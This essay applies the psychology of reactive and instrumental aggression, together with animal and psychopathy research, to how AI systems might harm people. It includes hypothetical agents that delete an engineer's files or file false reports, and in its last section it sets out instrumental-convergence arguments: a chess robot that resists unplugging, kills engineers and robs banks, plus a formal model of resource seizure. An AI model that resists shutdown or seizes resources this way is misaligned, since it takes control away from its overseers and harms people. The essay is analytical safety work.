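# Reactive and instrumental aggression as two routes to AI hostility toward humans

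## The two kinds of aggression and the AI terms needed to apply them

Psychologists who study aggression commonly divide it into two kinds. Reactive aggression is a usually angry response to provocation, threat or frustration. Instrumental aggression is a means to another goal. The division goes back to at least 1961, and most of the evidence for it comes from schoolchildren, prisoners, patients and student volunteers. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because today's most capable AI systems learn from enormous quantities of human writing, which contains many examples of both kinds. Such a system might harm people because it has learned something like a grudge from human text, or it might harm them without anything like anger because they stand in the way of its goal. These two routes to harm might have different warning signs and need different remedies.

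A boy gets a hard shove from behind in a school corridor, turns round red in the face and shoves back. He wants only to hurt the other boy. In another case, a teenager spends a week working out which younger pupil carries cash and which alley that pupil takes home. He waits there and twists the pupil's arm until he gets the money. He has no quarrel with the pupil and would not have used violence if he could have taken the money without it.

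Both boys commit aggression. *Human Aggression* (Anderson and Bushman, 2002) defines it as behaviour towards another individual with the immediate intent to cause harm, where the aggressor believes that the act will harm the target and that the target wants to avoid it. Accidents don't count because the harm isn't intended. A dentist's drilling doesn't count either, because the dentist believes that the patient accepts the pain.

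The word "immediate" matters because the teenager wants money and, in one sense, does not want to hurt anybody. But he does mean to hurt the pupil's arm as a step towards getting the money. Anderson and Bushman therefore separate proximate goals from ultimate ones. In their account, all aggression has harm as a proximate goal, and the kinds differ in their ultimate goal, which is typically harm in assault and profit in robbery. This distinction allows for mixed motives. A robber may also enjoy frightening people, and the boy in the corridor may have some idea that shoving back will prevent the next shove.

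### From Buss to Dodge and Coie

In 1961, the psychologist Arnold Buss distinguished two kinds of aggression much as psychologists do now. *The Effects of Thwarting of Aggression on Subsequent Aggression* (Spector, Penner and Hawkins, 1975) summarises his scheme, in which angry aggression aims at another's injury or suffering, and instrumental aggression aims at a reward or at obeying a command. Buss's *The Psychology of Aggression* (1961) also separates attack, anger and hostility, which everyday speech conflates. An attack is a brief act, anger is an emotion that rises and subsides about as quickly, and hostility is a lasting attitude of ill will that may never be expressed in words or blows.

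Buss wanted to keep intent out of the definition of aggression. He argued that intent is private, that people cannot always put it into words, and that what they do say about it may be wrong. Later psychologists mostly put intent back in, with good reason, since without it a robber is hard to distinguish from someone who hurts a stranger by accident. But Buss's concern was reasonable, and it also applies when the possible aggressor is a machine.

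Seymour Feshbach's work in the 1960s contributed to the same line of thought, while Leonard Berkowitz concentrated on angry aggression. Berkowitz started from a 1939 hypothesis that frustration, meaning a blocked goal, leads to aggression. He revised it in *Frustration-aggression hypothesis*, arguing that frustration creates an urge to attack only to the degree that it feels bad. Other unpleasant things can then create the same urge, and Anderson and Bushman list loud noise, heat and foul smells among them. In Berkowitz's account, the bad feeling automatically stirs up thoughts, memories and bodily reactions associated with both fighting and fleeing, and these give rise to rudimentary anger and fear. Judgments about blame or consequences come later, if at all. In *Aggression*, a long survey of the field, Berkowitz acknowledged that some assaults are deliberate and committed for gain, but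 held that many are highly emotional and that each kind needs its own methods of control.

Kenneth Dodge and John Coie brought these strands together in 1987. In *Similarities and differences in impulsive/premeditated and reactive/proactive bimodal classifications of aggression*, Babcock, Tharp and colleagues (2014) describe the resulting distinction as one between a reactive aggressor pushed by provocation and a proactive aggressor pulled by an expected reward. Dodge and Coie also gave teachers a short questionnaire for telling the two apart. One item describes a child who strikes back when teased, and another describes a child who uses physical force to dominate.

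By then, researchers were using many names for the two kinds of aggression. "Hostile", "affective", "impulsive" and "emotional" aggression usually mean roughly what Dodge and Coie meant by "reactive", while "proactive", "predatory", "premeditated" and "cold-blooded" are rough equivalents of "instrumental". But Babcock and colleagues report that when young adults completed one questionnaire based on the impulsive/premeditated pair and another based on the reactive/proactive pair, only 38% fell into the corresponding category on both.

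Planned revenge shows how the labels can come apart. The premeditated scale has items about revenge and the proactive scale has none. A man who broods for a month over an insult and then attacks has certainly premeditated the attack, yet the insult set it off and injury is the point of it. Sorting by trigger and aim puts him with the reactive aggressors. That seems the better way to sort, at least for anyone who wants to know what would make him stop. (Some researchers, Bushman and Anderson among them, would drop the two-way division altogether.)

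### What happens between the provocation and the blow

The best-known account of how the two kinds arise is the social information-processing model, which Nicki Crick and Dodge set out in its current form in 1994. It divides the moment before an act into steps. The act might be a girl's response to finding her drawing torn and a classmate's elbow on it. In *A Dual-Mode Social-Information-Processing Model*, Verhoef, van Dijk and de Castro (2022) list six steps and describe how children with aggressive-behaviour problems tend to differ from their peers in how they go through them.

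1. She notices cues: the tear, the elbow, the look on the classmate's face. Aggressive children take in more of the hostile cues and fewer of the others.
2. She interprets them. Was it an accident, or did he mean it? Aggressive children more often conclude that he meant it.
3. She settles on a goal, such as saving the drawing, keeping a friend or getting even. Revenge and personal gain come up more often among aggressive children.
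4. She finds possible responses. She could ask what happened, tell the teacher or tear up something of his. Aggressive children think of more aggressive options.
5. She evaluates them: what would follow, whether she could pull it off, whether it would be right. Aggressive children judge aggression and its results less harshly.
6. She acts.

At every step the child draws on past experience. A child who has often been victimised may come to expect the same treatment from everyone, including people who mean no harm.

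Reactive aggression departs from the normal course early, when a person notices and interprets what others do. The usual cause is hostile attribution bias, the tendency to read ambiguous acts by others as deliberately hostile. If the girl is sure the classmate tore her drawing on purpose, hitting him may seem fair to her, and her reasoning from that point on may be sound. Instrumental aggression departs later, at choosing goals and evaluating responses. The teenager in the alley may read his victim correctly, but he puts the money first and expects the attack to work. Aggressors like him tend to overrate their own power and underrate the consequences, according to *Psychosocial Correlates of Reactive and Proactive Aggression among Protesters*.

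Crick and Dodge put this division of labour to a direct test in *Social information-processing mechanisms in reactive and proactive aggression* (1996). From 624 children aged nine to twelve they picked out reactive-aggressive, proactive-aggressive and nonaggressive groups, and then gave the children short hypothetical stories about dealings with peers. They had three predictions:

- Only the reactive-aggressive children would show a hostile bias when judging a peer's intentions after a provocation.
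- Only the proactive-aggressive children would take a relatively favourable view of aggression and its consequences.
- Proactive-aggressive children would choose instrumental goals over relational ones, such as getting on with the other child, more often than nonaggressive children.

All three predictions received at least partial support. Babcock and colleagues report that the reactive children saw hostile intent in ambiguous acts more often than their nonaggressive peers, and that the proactive children were less inclined towards goals that would improve a relationship. The qualification "partial" matters because two of the predictions contain the word "only".

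The following year, Dodge, Lochman and colleagues (1997) reported similar results in *Reactive and proactive aggression in school children*, which sorted 585 boys and girls into reactive, proactive, combined and nonaggressive groups. Only the reactive groups showed poor noticing of cues, poor problem-solving and histories of physical abuse, while only the proactive groups expected aggression to bring good results. A later review by Martinelli and colleagues, cited in *Attributional and attentional bias in children with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits*, also found that hostile attribution bias is linked more consistently to reactive aggression than to proactive aggression. This difference in consistency is a weaker claim than saying that a trait occurs only in one group, and probably a safer one.

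Much of this evidence comes from responses to stories. In *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims*, an experimenter read children four stories, each with simple line drawings. In them, another child hurts you, ruins your drawing, refuses to let you join a game or takes your toy, and the stories don't make clear whether the child meant it. The experimenter then asked why it had happened and whether the other child was trying to be mean. Of the answers, 58% attributed the harm to accident and 15% to purpose. van Dijk, Hubbard and colleagues (2021), in *Do Distinct Groups of Reactively and Proactively Aggressive Children Exist?*, measured perceived intent on a scale from "totally by accident" to "totally on purpose".

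*Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood* reports that just over two thirds of four-year-olds in a Brazilian cohort attributed hostile intent. The researchers asked a closed question about whether the character was mean, which may have raised that share. The children who saw hostility at four were no more aggressive at six or seven. That fits a proposal by Dodge (2006), in *Translational science in action*, that hostile attribution is universal in humans and that people learn benign attribution through socialisation. On this view, researchers need to explain why an aggressive ten-year-old did not learn to attribute benign intent.

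The process is often less deliberate than the six steps suggest. Verhoef and colleagues argue that children also have a fast, automatic route, which skips everything between noticing a cue and acting on it. Memory holds ready-made links of the form "if frustrated, then fight", and a very agitated child acts on one. Part of their evidence is a 1990 experiment with aggressive children whose peers had rejected them. These children proposed more ways of escalating a conflict than nonaggressive children did when told to give the first solution that came to mind, but not when told to wait twenty seconds and consider alternatives.

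### Harm as a by-product

Much harm is not aggression of either kind. A factory owner who dumps waste in a river to save money may make a village ill. The villagers would rather avoid this, so the case differs from the dentist's, and the owner may know about it, so it is hardly an accident. But the owner does not aim at the illness, even as a step towards something else. This is by-product harm, which an agent causes while pursuing a goal, without aiming at the harm.

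A rough test for telling instrumental aggression from by-product harm is whether the plan would still work without the harm. The robbery would fail without the pain in the pupil's arm, but the factory would save just as much money if the villagers were immune to the waste. Clearing people out of the way can be either kind. Knocking out a guard to reach a safe is instrumental aggression, because the plan depends on disabling the guard. Flooding a valley for a reservoir without checking who lives there is by-product harm, though it may kill far more people.

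The two kinds of aggression also differ in what ends the harm. Experiments by Spector and colleagues give some reason to think that blocking an angry person can prolong reactive aggression. In the first, a confederate of the experimenters angered some male students by giving them needlessly strong electric shocks, and the students then expected a turn at the controls. The angered students chose stronger and longer shocks than the others did. Aggression also tended to rise when something prevented the students from taking their turn, most of all when the confederate had jammed the equipment on purpose. In the second experiment, students whom the confederate had angered and then deliberately blocked were still more aggressive than a control group a day later, but after a week the difference was no longer statistically significant. The groups had only five to ten men each, so the evidence is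 suggestive at best.

| | Trigger | End sought | What makes the harm stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reactive aggression** | A provocation, threat or frustration, real or imagined | The target's injury or suffering, sometimes also an end to the threat | The anger fades, the aggressor feels even, or the act turns out not to have been hostile |
| **Instrumental aggression** | A goal, plus the expectation that harming someone will help to reach it | Money, control, access or some other gain | The aggressor gets the gain, finds a cheaper way to it, or expects the attack to fail or cost too much |
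| **By-product harm** | A goal whose pursuit happens to affect others | The goal itself; the harm contributes nothing | The activity ends, or changes so that the harm no longer follows |

### The AI terms

The AI systems in this report are mostly large language models, programs that produce text one word or word fragment at a time. A model starts as a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set to random values. In pretraining, the developers' software runs human text through the network, including novels, news reports, court records and forum quarrels. At each point the network predicts what comes next, and the software adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. The developers don't write in a rule about anger, but a network that has to continue a scene in which one brother spits at another's feet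 will predict the text better if its weights capture how people tend to react to that.

Psychologists call that sort of knowledge a script. Anderson and Bushman describe a script as a set of ideas about a situation and how to act in it, so well rehearsed that it works as a single unit. They give the example of a child who has seen several thousand disputes on television settled with a gun. Human writing contains a great many enmity scripts, which are learned sequences of this kind that run from a trigger, such as insult or betrayal, to a hostile response.

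After pretraining, a network will continue more or less any text in any voice, including a hostile one. In post-training, developers train it further on sample conversations, judgements about which of two answers is better, and tasks with checkable results, until it answers fairly consistently as one character, a helpful and even-tempered assistant. Because this adjusts the pretrained weights rather than replacing them, the model can still write a convincing death threat for a villain in a thriller, even if the assistant character never threatens anyone.

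Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed, but the activations change with every word. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes from a text to predict the next word. Researchers can record them, which makes two methods possible.

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. To build one for anger, a researcher runs passages with and without an angry character through the model, records the activations, and fits a formula that distinguishes the two sets. If the formula also works on new passages, the activations carry information about anger, but the anger may not be the model's. The probe could also detect anger while the model is calmly summarising an angry letter. Nor can a probe show by itself that the model's behaviour depends on the information the probe detects.

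Researchers test for that dependence by steering the model. They subtract the average activations on the calm passages from the average on the angry ones to get a direction, *v*. While the model is writing something else, they replace its activations *h* at some layer of the network with *h* + α*v*, where the number α sets the strength and sign of the change. If the model becomes vindictive when α is positive and milder when α is negative, the direction affects its behaviour. A functional state is an internal pattern that affects a model's behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not the model feels anything.

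These methods partly answer Buss's complaint about intent. A model's explanation of why it did something may be wrong, as a person's may, and post-training shapes how the model describes itself, but activations provide at least a second source of evidence about its intent.

Suppose a model working as a coding agent, which runs commands on a computer by itself, deletes a folder of an engineer's work. If the engineer had been abusing the model all afternoon, and it would otherwise have left the folder alone, the deletion resembles reactive aggression. If the model deleted the folder to make the engineer miss a deadline, and so steer the project towards the outcome it was instructed to favour, the deletion is instrumental. If it deleted the folder because it was short of disk space and the folder was large, the loss of the work is a by-product. The log of commands could look the same in all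 three cases. Telling them apart takes evidence about what led to the deletion, which can come from the earlier conversation, repeat runs with the insults removed or the disk enlarged, and the model's activations.

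## How well the distinction holds in people and animals

Sorting a folder deletion into one of three cases assumes that reactive and instrumental aggression really differ. Some psychologists who specialize in aggression doubt that the distinction is worth keeping. In 2001, Bushman and Anderson proposed to allow it "a dignified death". They granted that it had helped early theories develop and still captures important features of aggression in animals, but they thought it had outlived its usefulness for humans.

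### The case for dropping it

Critics mainly object that the dichotomy confuses why people attack with how they come to do it. Traditionally, reactive aggression is impulsive and meant to hurt someone, while instrumental aggression is planned and serves another goal. But an experienced mugger whose motive is money may punch a victim automatically, before the man has had time to refuse. In a chapter for *The Sage Handbook of Social Psychology*, Anderson and Huesmann (2003) also note that people who often use aggression to get what they want can come to do so habitually and impulsively. They add that some angry outbursts appear to be coldly calculated.

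The other complaint is that a single act can have mixed motives. A father who hits his son for stealing may be furious and want the boy to suffer, but also want the stealing to stop. Bushman and Anderson would explain such acts through learned knowledge, including scripts, that involves both emotion and calculation. In an example from Anderson and Bushman, a person's script for dealing with insults might be to retaliate only if anger is high or fear is low. They also think the old division does practical harm, since many treatments for chronically aggressive people fail by addressing only one type of aggression.

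A blog post, *All aggression is instrumental* (2017), goes further. It argues that aggression is intentional by definition, and that people act intentionally to serve social motives, such as protecting themselves, acquiring resources or restoring a reputation. All aggression therefore serves some such motive, including snapping at a colleague. On this view, "to cause harm" can't be the motive, because the intent to harm is already part of the definition. Citing it would be like explaining why a woman ran for a bus by saying that she moved her legs quickly. The post also argues that the textbook case of instrumental aggression is reactive too, because a robber who shoots a guard is responding to the guard's being in the way.

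Social interaction theory, which James Tedeschi and Richard Felson set out in 1994, is similar to this view but more careful. In Anderson and Bushman's summary, it describes the aggressor as a decision-maker who weighs possible rewards and drawbacks and how likely each is. Even a hostile attack may have a rational goal, such as making the next provocation less likely.

### Replies to the critics

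The argument from the definition fails because it overlooks the difference between proximate and ultimate goals. Only some aggressors want the harm for its own sake. A man who secretly slashes his neighbour's tyres may be one of them. If the neighbour blames local teenagers, the man has neither restored his reputation nor taught the neighbour a lesson. Perhaps he did it to feel better, but in that sense eating cake is instrumental too, and the word no longer separates him from the mugger. The two men still differ in a way that would matter to their victims, since the mugger would be willing to take an unattended wallet and hurt nobody.

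Deterrence is harder to classify. Sell (2012), in *Revenge can be more fully understood by making distinctions*, finds it compelling that revenge driven by anger is designed to discourage people from harming the avenger. If so, anger has a purpose, but an angry person need not have it in mind, just as a hungry person need not think about energy reserves. The man with the knife keeps going even though his secrecy means he won't deter anyone.

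Reidy, Shelley-Tremblay and Lilienfeld (2011) argue in *Psychopathy, reactive aggression, and precarious proclamations* that the two variants can exist even though real acts are rarely purely one or the other. They also note that Bushman and Anderson still separate aggressive acts by their ultimate goals. The dispute is therefore much smaller than calls to abandon the distinction suggest. The two sides disagree mainly about whether labels that also carry assumptions about speed, anger and planning are useful.

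### What the correlations show

The reply about mixtures works only if researchers can tell the two kinds of aggression apart. One way to check is to score many children on both kinds and correlate the scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship. By the early 2000s, published correlations ran from −0.10 to 0.87, too wide a range to be much use as an answer.

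A 2007 meta-analysis examined why these correlations vary. It covered research on children and adolescents from January 1950 to July 2003. Of the 116 studies checked, it included 45, of which 12 were unpublished, giving 51 correlations from 17,965 participants. The pooled correlation between reactive and instrumental aggression was 0.64, so one score accounted for about 41% of the variation in the other. How aggression was measured made the largest difference to the correlation.

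| How researchers measured aggression | Correlations | Participants | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 40 | 17,034 | 0.70 |
| Laboratory game | 4 | 357 | 0.45 |
| Direct observation | 7 | 574 | 0.20 |

In the laboratory game, a child played pinball against an unseen opponent. The child could press one button to disrupt the opponent's play, which could help the child win, or another to send the opponent an unpleasant noise, which could not help the child win. Researchers counted the first as instrumental aggression and the second as hostile aggression. Since the rules allowed both, it is doubtful that pressing either button shows a real wish to hurt.

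Questionnaires can make reactive and instrumental aggression hard to separate, because a teacher who thinks of a boy as a troublemaker may mark him high on every item. The items add to the problem by mixing the form of aggression with its function. Dodge and Coie's items about striking back and dominating by force both describe physical acts, so a boy who hits a lot can score high on both whatever his reasons. An observer in the playground sees what happened just before the blow and what the boy got out of it. When Price and Dodge used both methods on the same children in 1989, the teachers' ratings of the two kinds correlated at 0.83 and the observers' counts at 0.05.

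Questionnaires that measure form and function separately gave a lower pooled correlation (0.42) than the rest (0.72), but the lower figure is based on only three results (−0.10, 0.18 and 0.85). The observational evidence is also limited. All seven correlations came from three studies, and none of the children was older than nine.

Noise might also explain some of the low observational figure. Random error in two measures shrinks the correlation between them:

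observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that isn't error. It could be poor if observers see each child fight only once or twice. With a reliability of 0.3 for both measures, a true correlation of 0.64 would appear as 0.19, which is close to the pooled result. But for a true correlation of 0.83 to appear as the 0.05 that Price and Dodge got from their observers, the reliabilities would have to average about 0.06, which would make the observations almost worthless. So error probably isn't the full explanation.

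Questionnaires rate children, whereas observers classify single acts, and the same child can commit two quite different kinds of act. van Dijk and colleagues therefore ask separately whether children have different reasons for aggression and whether they fall into different groups. The evidence for groups is weaker. Maneiro, Argudo and Gómez-Fraguela (2022), in *Distinctiveness of Reactive and Proactive Aggression from a Variable- and Person-based Approach*, studied 231 juvenile offenders and 321 other young people. Their factor analysis supported two kinds of aggression. But when they sorted the young people into groups, they found a low-aggression group, a moderately reactive group and a mixed group, with no purely proactive one. The mixed group had the most severe problems in both samples.

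So the labels "reactive" and "instrumental" fit acts better than people. This helps when applying them to AI, because the same model may take part in millions of unrelated conversations, and there is little reason to expect one label to cover all of them.

### Rage and hunting in animals

The best physical evidence for the distinction comes from electrical stimulation of the brain. Stimulating certain points in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, quickly makes an animal attack, and the kind of attack depends on the point stimulated. According to *The Role of the Lateral Hypothalamus in Violent Intraspecific Aggression* (Haller, 2018), areas towards the middle and underside control fighting with the animal's own species, while areas towards the side control attacks on prey.

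The two attacks also look different. A cat in defensive rage shows massive activation of the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate and breathing. Predatory attack, which researchers call quiet-biting attack, involves no such activation. *Psychoanalysis and Affective Neuroscience* adds that animals will work to stimulate their own predatory circuit, as if they enjoyed it, and that in species that don't eat meat the corresponding region becomes active during the search for food. This evidence suggests that predatory attack has more in common with foraging than with defensive rage.

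*Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* describes how Fernandez de Molina and Hunsperger traced the rage circuit in cats by stimulating and damaging parts of it. Stimulating any of three connected regions provoked rage. From highest to lowest, these were the medial amygdala, the medial hypothalamus and the periaqueductal gray in the midbrain. Damage to the hypothalamus or the periaqueductal gray abolished the rage that came from stimulating the amygdala. Rage from the hypothalamus needed the periaqueductal gray but not the amygdala, and rage from the periaqueductal gray needed neither of the others. After small lesions in the "hissing zone" of the periaqueductal gray, cats that met a dog neither hissed nor attacked.

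*Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation for the Modulation of Aggressive Behavior* reports that in mice, stimulating one part of the ventromedial hypothalamus triggers physical attack, and inactivating it inhibits fighting between males and attacks by mothers. The separation is less clear in the periaqueductal gray. Franklin (2019), in *Recent Advancements Surrounding the Role of the Periaqueductal Gray*, describes this region as essential to both hunting and defence, though rodent studies suggest that a particular part of it is involved in hunting.

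Haller's own group found a more serious complication in rats whose bodies produced abnormally low levels of glucocorticoids, a class of stress hormone. These rats attack an opponent's head, throat or belly without the usual warning signals. The lateral hypothalamus, supposedly the hunting area, became strongly active during these fights, but not during the same kind of fight in normal rats. Haller argues that this activity helps to cause the violence, and therefore proposes that violent aggression combines the mechanisms of rivalry and predation. Even if the pathways are separate, then, both may take part in a single attack.

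*Maladaptive Aggression* cautions that the split between predatory and affective aggression resembles the one between proactive and reactive aggression but applies mainly to animal research. A cat stalking a mouse is not a very good model of human instrumental aggression, which can take days of planning and some understanding of the victim. A language model has no hypothalamus, so the animal work can't show that the two kinds of aggression would be separate inside one. It does show that a brain can produce a lethal attack without rage, so calm behavior is a poor sign of safety.

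### Psychopathy and cold violence

Psychopathy, a personality pattern that includes shallow emotion, little empathy and a lack of remorse, provides another test of the distinction. If instrumental violence doesn't depend on anger, people with psychopathy should be especially prone to it, but not necessarily more prone than others to violence in a rage.

Reidy and colleagues reviewed the behavioural, cognitive and biological research and found a clear association between psychopathy and instrumental aggression, but no robust association with reactive aggression. Some studies even suggested that psychopathy might protect against reactive aggression. This went against a widely held view. James Blair and others had written that psychopathy raises the risk of reactive aggression, and Reidy had said something similar about both kinds in 2008.

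The standard psychopathy checklist has two main parts, one for emotional detachment and one for social deviance, which includes impulsivity and aggression. Another paper by Reidy describes two studies by Cornell and colleagues (1996), who compared offenders with a history of instrumental aggression with offenders whose history was only reactive. The instrumental group was more psychopathic in both studies. In the first, however, it scored higher only on social deviance, and a theory of cold violence would predict a difference in emotional detachment. In the second, the groups differed on both parts. Using the checklist to explain aggression is also somewhat circular, because aggression counts toward the score.

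Physiological evidence is consistent with the review. *Proactive and Reactive Aggression Subgroups in Typically Developing Children* links proactive aggression to psychopathic traits and a low resting heart rate, and reactive aggression to poor self-control and emotional over-reaction. Psychopathy's link to instrumental violence seems firmer than its link to reactive violence, which is still disputed.

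### Cases that strain the labels

A woman whose business partner cheated her spends six years working her way up at his largest customer so that she can cancel the contract that keeps him solvent. Like the man who broods for a month over an insult, she is a reactive aggressor, though her plan is not at all impulsive. She may no longer be agitated. Anderson and Bushman describe Dolf Zillmann's theory that people who attribute their agitation to anger stay ready to attack for as long as they think of themselves as angry, even after their bodies have calmed down. Sell treats anger and hatred as separate motives, so he would also ask which of them drives her revenge.

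A hired killer who acts for the fee is easy to classify as an instrumental aggressor. His client, however, may loathe the victim and want nothing except the death, so one killing can have two aggressors of different kinds. An investigator who looked only at the killer would miss the client's hostility.

Anger in a negotiation is harder to classify. A union official might shout and slam a folder on the table to get a better offer from the employer. If he is pretending to be angry, this is instrumental aggression without arousal, or possibly not aggression at all if he doesn't mean to hurt or frighten anyone. But he may actually be furious and let it show because he has noticed that it works. A video could look the same in all three cases.

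A soldier who shoots because his officers order him to is an instrumental aggressor in Buss's scheme. After a sniper kills his closest friend, he wants the enemy dead. His orders haven't changed, and his next shot may look the same as the last. The change would show if he were ordered to cease fire or an enemy soldier walked out with raised hands, because he might still want to shoot. That enemy soldier may have had nothing to do with the friend's death. McCauley (2000), in *Some Things Psychologists Think They Know About Aggression and Violence*, regards two distinctions in the field as crucial, impulsive versus instrumental aggression and individual versus group aggression, and the soldier's hatred involves both.

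Some violence fits neither label. A group of young men who beat up a stranger for fun were not provoked and gain nothing except the pleasure of hurting him. *Personality disorders and violence* describes a scheme meant to cover such cases. It divides violence into impulsive and controlled, then divides each of those by whether the motive is appetitive, as when the attacker enjoys the suffering, or aversive.

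### Four dimensions in place of two boxes

In the hard cases, properties that the old labels group together do not all occur together. Four of these properties are worth assessing separately: what triggered the act, what its ultimate goal was, how much planning it involved, and how much emotional arousal accompanied it. Even if each had only two values, there would be sixteen combinations, and the traditional dichotomy describes two of them.

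| Case | Trigger | Ultimate end | Planning | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenge after six years | Betrayal | The partner's ruin | Very high | Possibly low by now |
| Hired killer | An offer of money | The fee | High | Low |
| Staged anger | A poor offer | A better one | Moderate | Low, despite appearances |
| Soldier under orders | A command | Obedience or the mission | Varies | Often high, mainly fear |
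| The same soldier later | His friend's death | Enemy deaths | Varies | High |
| Beating for fun | An easy target | The victim's suffering | Usually low | High, but not anger |

Anderson and Huesmann also replaced the dichotomies with four dimensions: how hostile or agitated the aggressor feels, how automatic the act is, whether the primary or ultimate goal is to harm the victim or to benefit the aggressor, and how far the aggressor considered the consequences. They separate automaticity from attention to consequences because people can take consequences into account quickly and without awareness. Planning, as used here, covers both, which loses some detail but leaves room in the list for the trigger, which theirs lacks. Without the trigger, it would be hard to tell the woman's revenge from an attack by someone who simply enjoyed ruining people, even though she would have left an honest partner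 alone and the other person would not.

Three of the four dimensions apply to an AI system whether or not it has feelings. For example, an AI agent that sells second-hand cameras online might file a false fraud report against a buyer after a rude exchange.

- **Trigger.** Developers can rerun the exchange many times with the rudeness removed. If the false reports stop, the rudeness was part of the cause.
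- **Ultimate end.** They can change what the report would achieve. An agent that files it only when it would protect the seller's rating is probably using it as a means. If the agent files it even when the sale is over and the report can bring the seller nothing, harm to the buyer becomes a more likely end, though the agent might also be copying a pattern from its training text with no further aim.
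- **Planning.** The log may show that the agent filed at once, or that it first spent two days collecting messages that it could quote out of context. A short log is weaker evidence, because some planning could take place in the model's activations without appearing in its output.

"End" here means whatever result the behaviour keeps producing as circumstances change, so a behaviour can have an end even if the agent doesn't want anything in the way a person does.

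Arousal is the exception. In people, the word covers a feeling, a bodily state and a set of effects on behaviour. Nobody knows how to check a model for the feeling, and a model has no body, but the effects can still be studied as a functional state. In Zillmann's theory, arousal fades slowly and can carry over from one event to the next, which suggests a test. Developers could follow the rude buyer with a polite customer who asks an ordinary question, and check whether the agent treats that customer worse than it otherwise would.

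## How an AI could harm people without hostility

An AI agent could show no anger on any test and still be dangerous. Writers on AI risk have argued for nearly twenty years that a capable system might harm or kill people simply because doing so helped it reach a goal that had nothing to do with them.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro said in a 2008 conference talk that even a chess-playing robot could cause harm (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009), and he developed the example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The robot's utility function, the rule by which it scores possible futures, counts only games won against good players. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it. If an engineer keeps trying, it has a reason to kill that engineer, since its utility function doesn't penalize murder. More computing power would also help it win,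 as would money for chess books and tutors, so it has reasons to break into computers and rob banks.

Omohundro compares the robot to a "paranoid human sociopath". "Paranoid" isn't quite right, because the robot correctly believes that the engineer is reaching for the plug. It has no hostile attribution bias and no ill will toward the engineer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008): "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but it can use your atoms for something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests that the machine feels an urge. He pointed out that many people have a good reason to fill in their tax returns, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

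### The argument premise by premise

The argument needs four premises:

1. The system has goals, in the sense that it chooses actions by their predicted effect on some outcome.
2. More resources and continued operation help with most goals.
3. People hold some of those resources or could switch the system off.
4. Nothing in the system's goals protects people.

A system that meets all four conditions has a reason to harm people. Whether it acts on that reason depends on what it can do without being stopped or punished.

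Bostrom supports the first premise only in part. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a sufficiently clever machine would not necessarily work out that murder is wrong and refrain from it. He argues that even if some moral facts would move every fully rational agent, a machine could be superb at prediction and planning and still lack whatever it takes to grasp them. Responding to a list of Yudkowsky's premises, the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he found the rest of that premise too full of jargon to judge. But the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so it doesn't establish whether a particular system has goals or what they are.

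Bostrom also thought in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. That claim was easier to defend then than it is now. He allowed one exception, a digital mind copied from a human brain, which might inherit the original's motives. Language models learn from human writing rather than being copied from a brain, but they might also inherit some human motives.

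Bostrom's second premise, which he calls instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. Even an AI told to make exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources to check and recheck the count, if checking had no drawback. He also lists exceptions. An agent without efficient technology may find that gathering resources takes more effort than it is worth. Rivals of similar power may already hold the available resources. A program that can copy itself may care little whether any one copy survives, though it would still have reason to preserve its goals.

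Staying switched on is the most disputed of these aims. *The Off-Switch Game* describes a debate in which some people argue that an AI would have no reason to resist shutdown unless someone had programmed it to preserve itself. The obvious reply is Omohundro's chess robot, which would resist shutdown even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself. *The shutdown problem* argues more cautiously that nobody can know for sure which goals future agents will have, but many goals are easier to achieve for an agent that prevents its own shutdown. There are exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to finish tonight's backup and then stop, which would gain nothing by staying on afterwards.

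### A mathematical version

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a small mathematical model. They divide the universe into *n* regions, where region *i* is in some state *sᵢ*. The agent's utility is a sum over the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent uses resources to act, and some actions bring in more resources than they use. Suppose people live in region *h* and the agent is indifferent to what happens there, so *U_h* is constant. Let *u* be the most utility the agent could get from all the other regions without outside resources. If it can take more resources from *h* than it uses in taking them, and can use them to get more than *u* elsewhere, then every optimal plan takes something from *h*. This is because any plan that takes nothing from *h* yields at most *u* plus the constant *U_h*, and the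 plan that takes these resources and uses them elsewhere yields more.

The result can still hold if the agent cares a little about the region. If the state of *h* can change the agent's utility by at most Δ, the result holds whenever the raid raises utility elsewhere above *u* + Δ.

In their toy example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit to flip a 0 to a 1, and it tries to maximize the number of 1s in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to region *h*, it burns every bit there, or all but one, as long as the other regions had enough 0s to flip. If it does care about *h*, it sets the bits to 1 where it can and burns most of the rest. Either way, it changes the region, which harms any inhabitants who valued its original pattern of 0s and 1s. An agent that cares about a region can therefore still harm the people in it if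 it cares about the wrong feature of that region.

The model describes an ideal maximiser that finds the best of all possible plans. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system can do this, but they say the model shows what an approximate maximiser would do if it could figure out how. The model doesn't cover systems that don't maximise anything, even approximately.

### People as threats and people as bystanders

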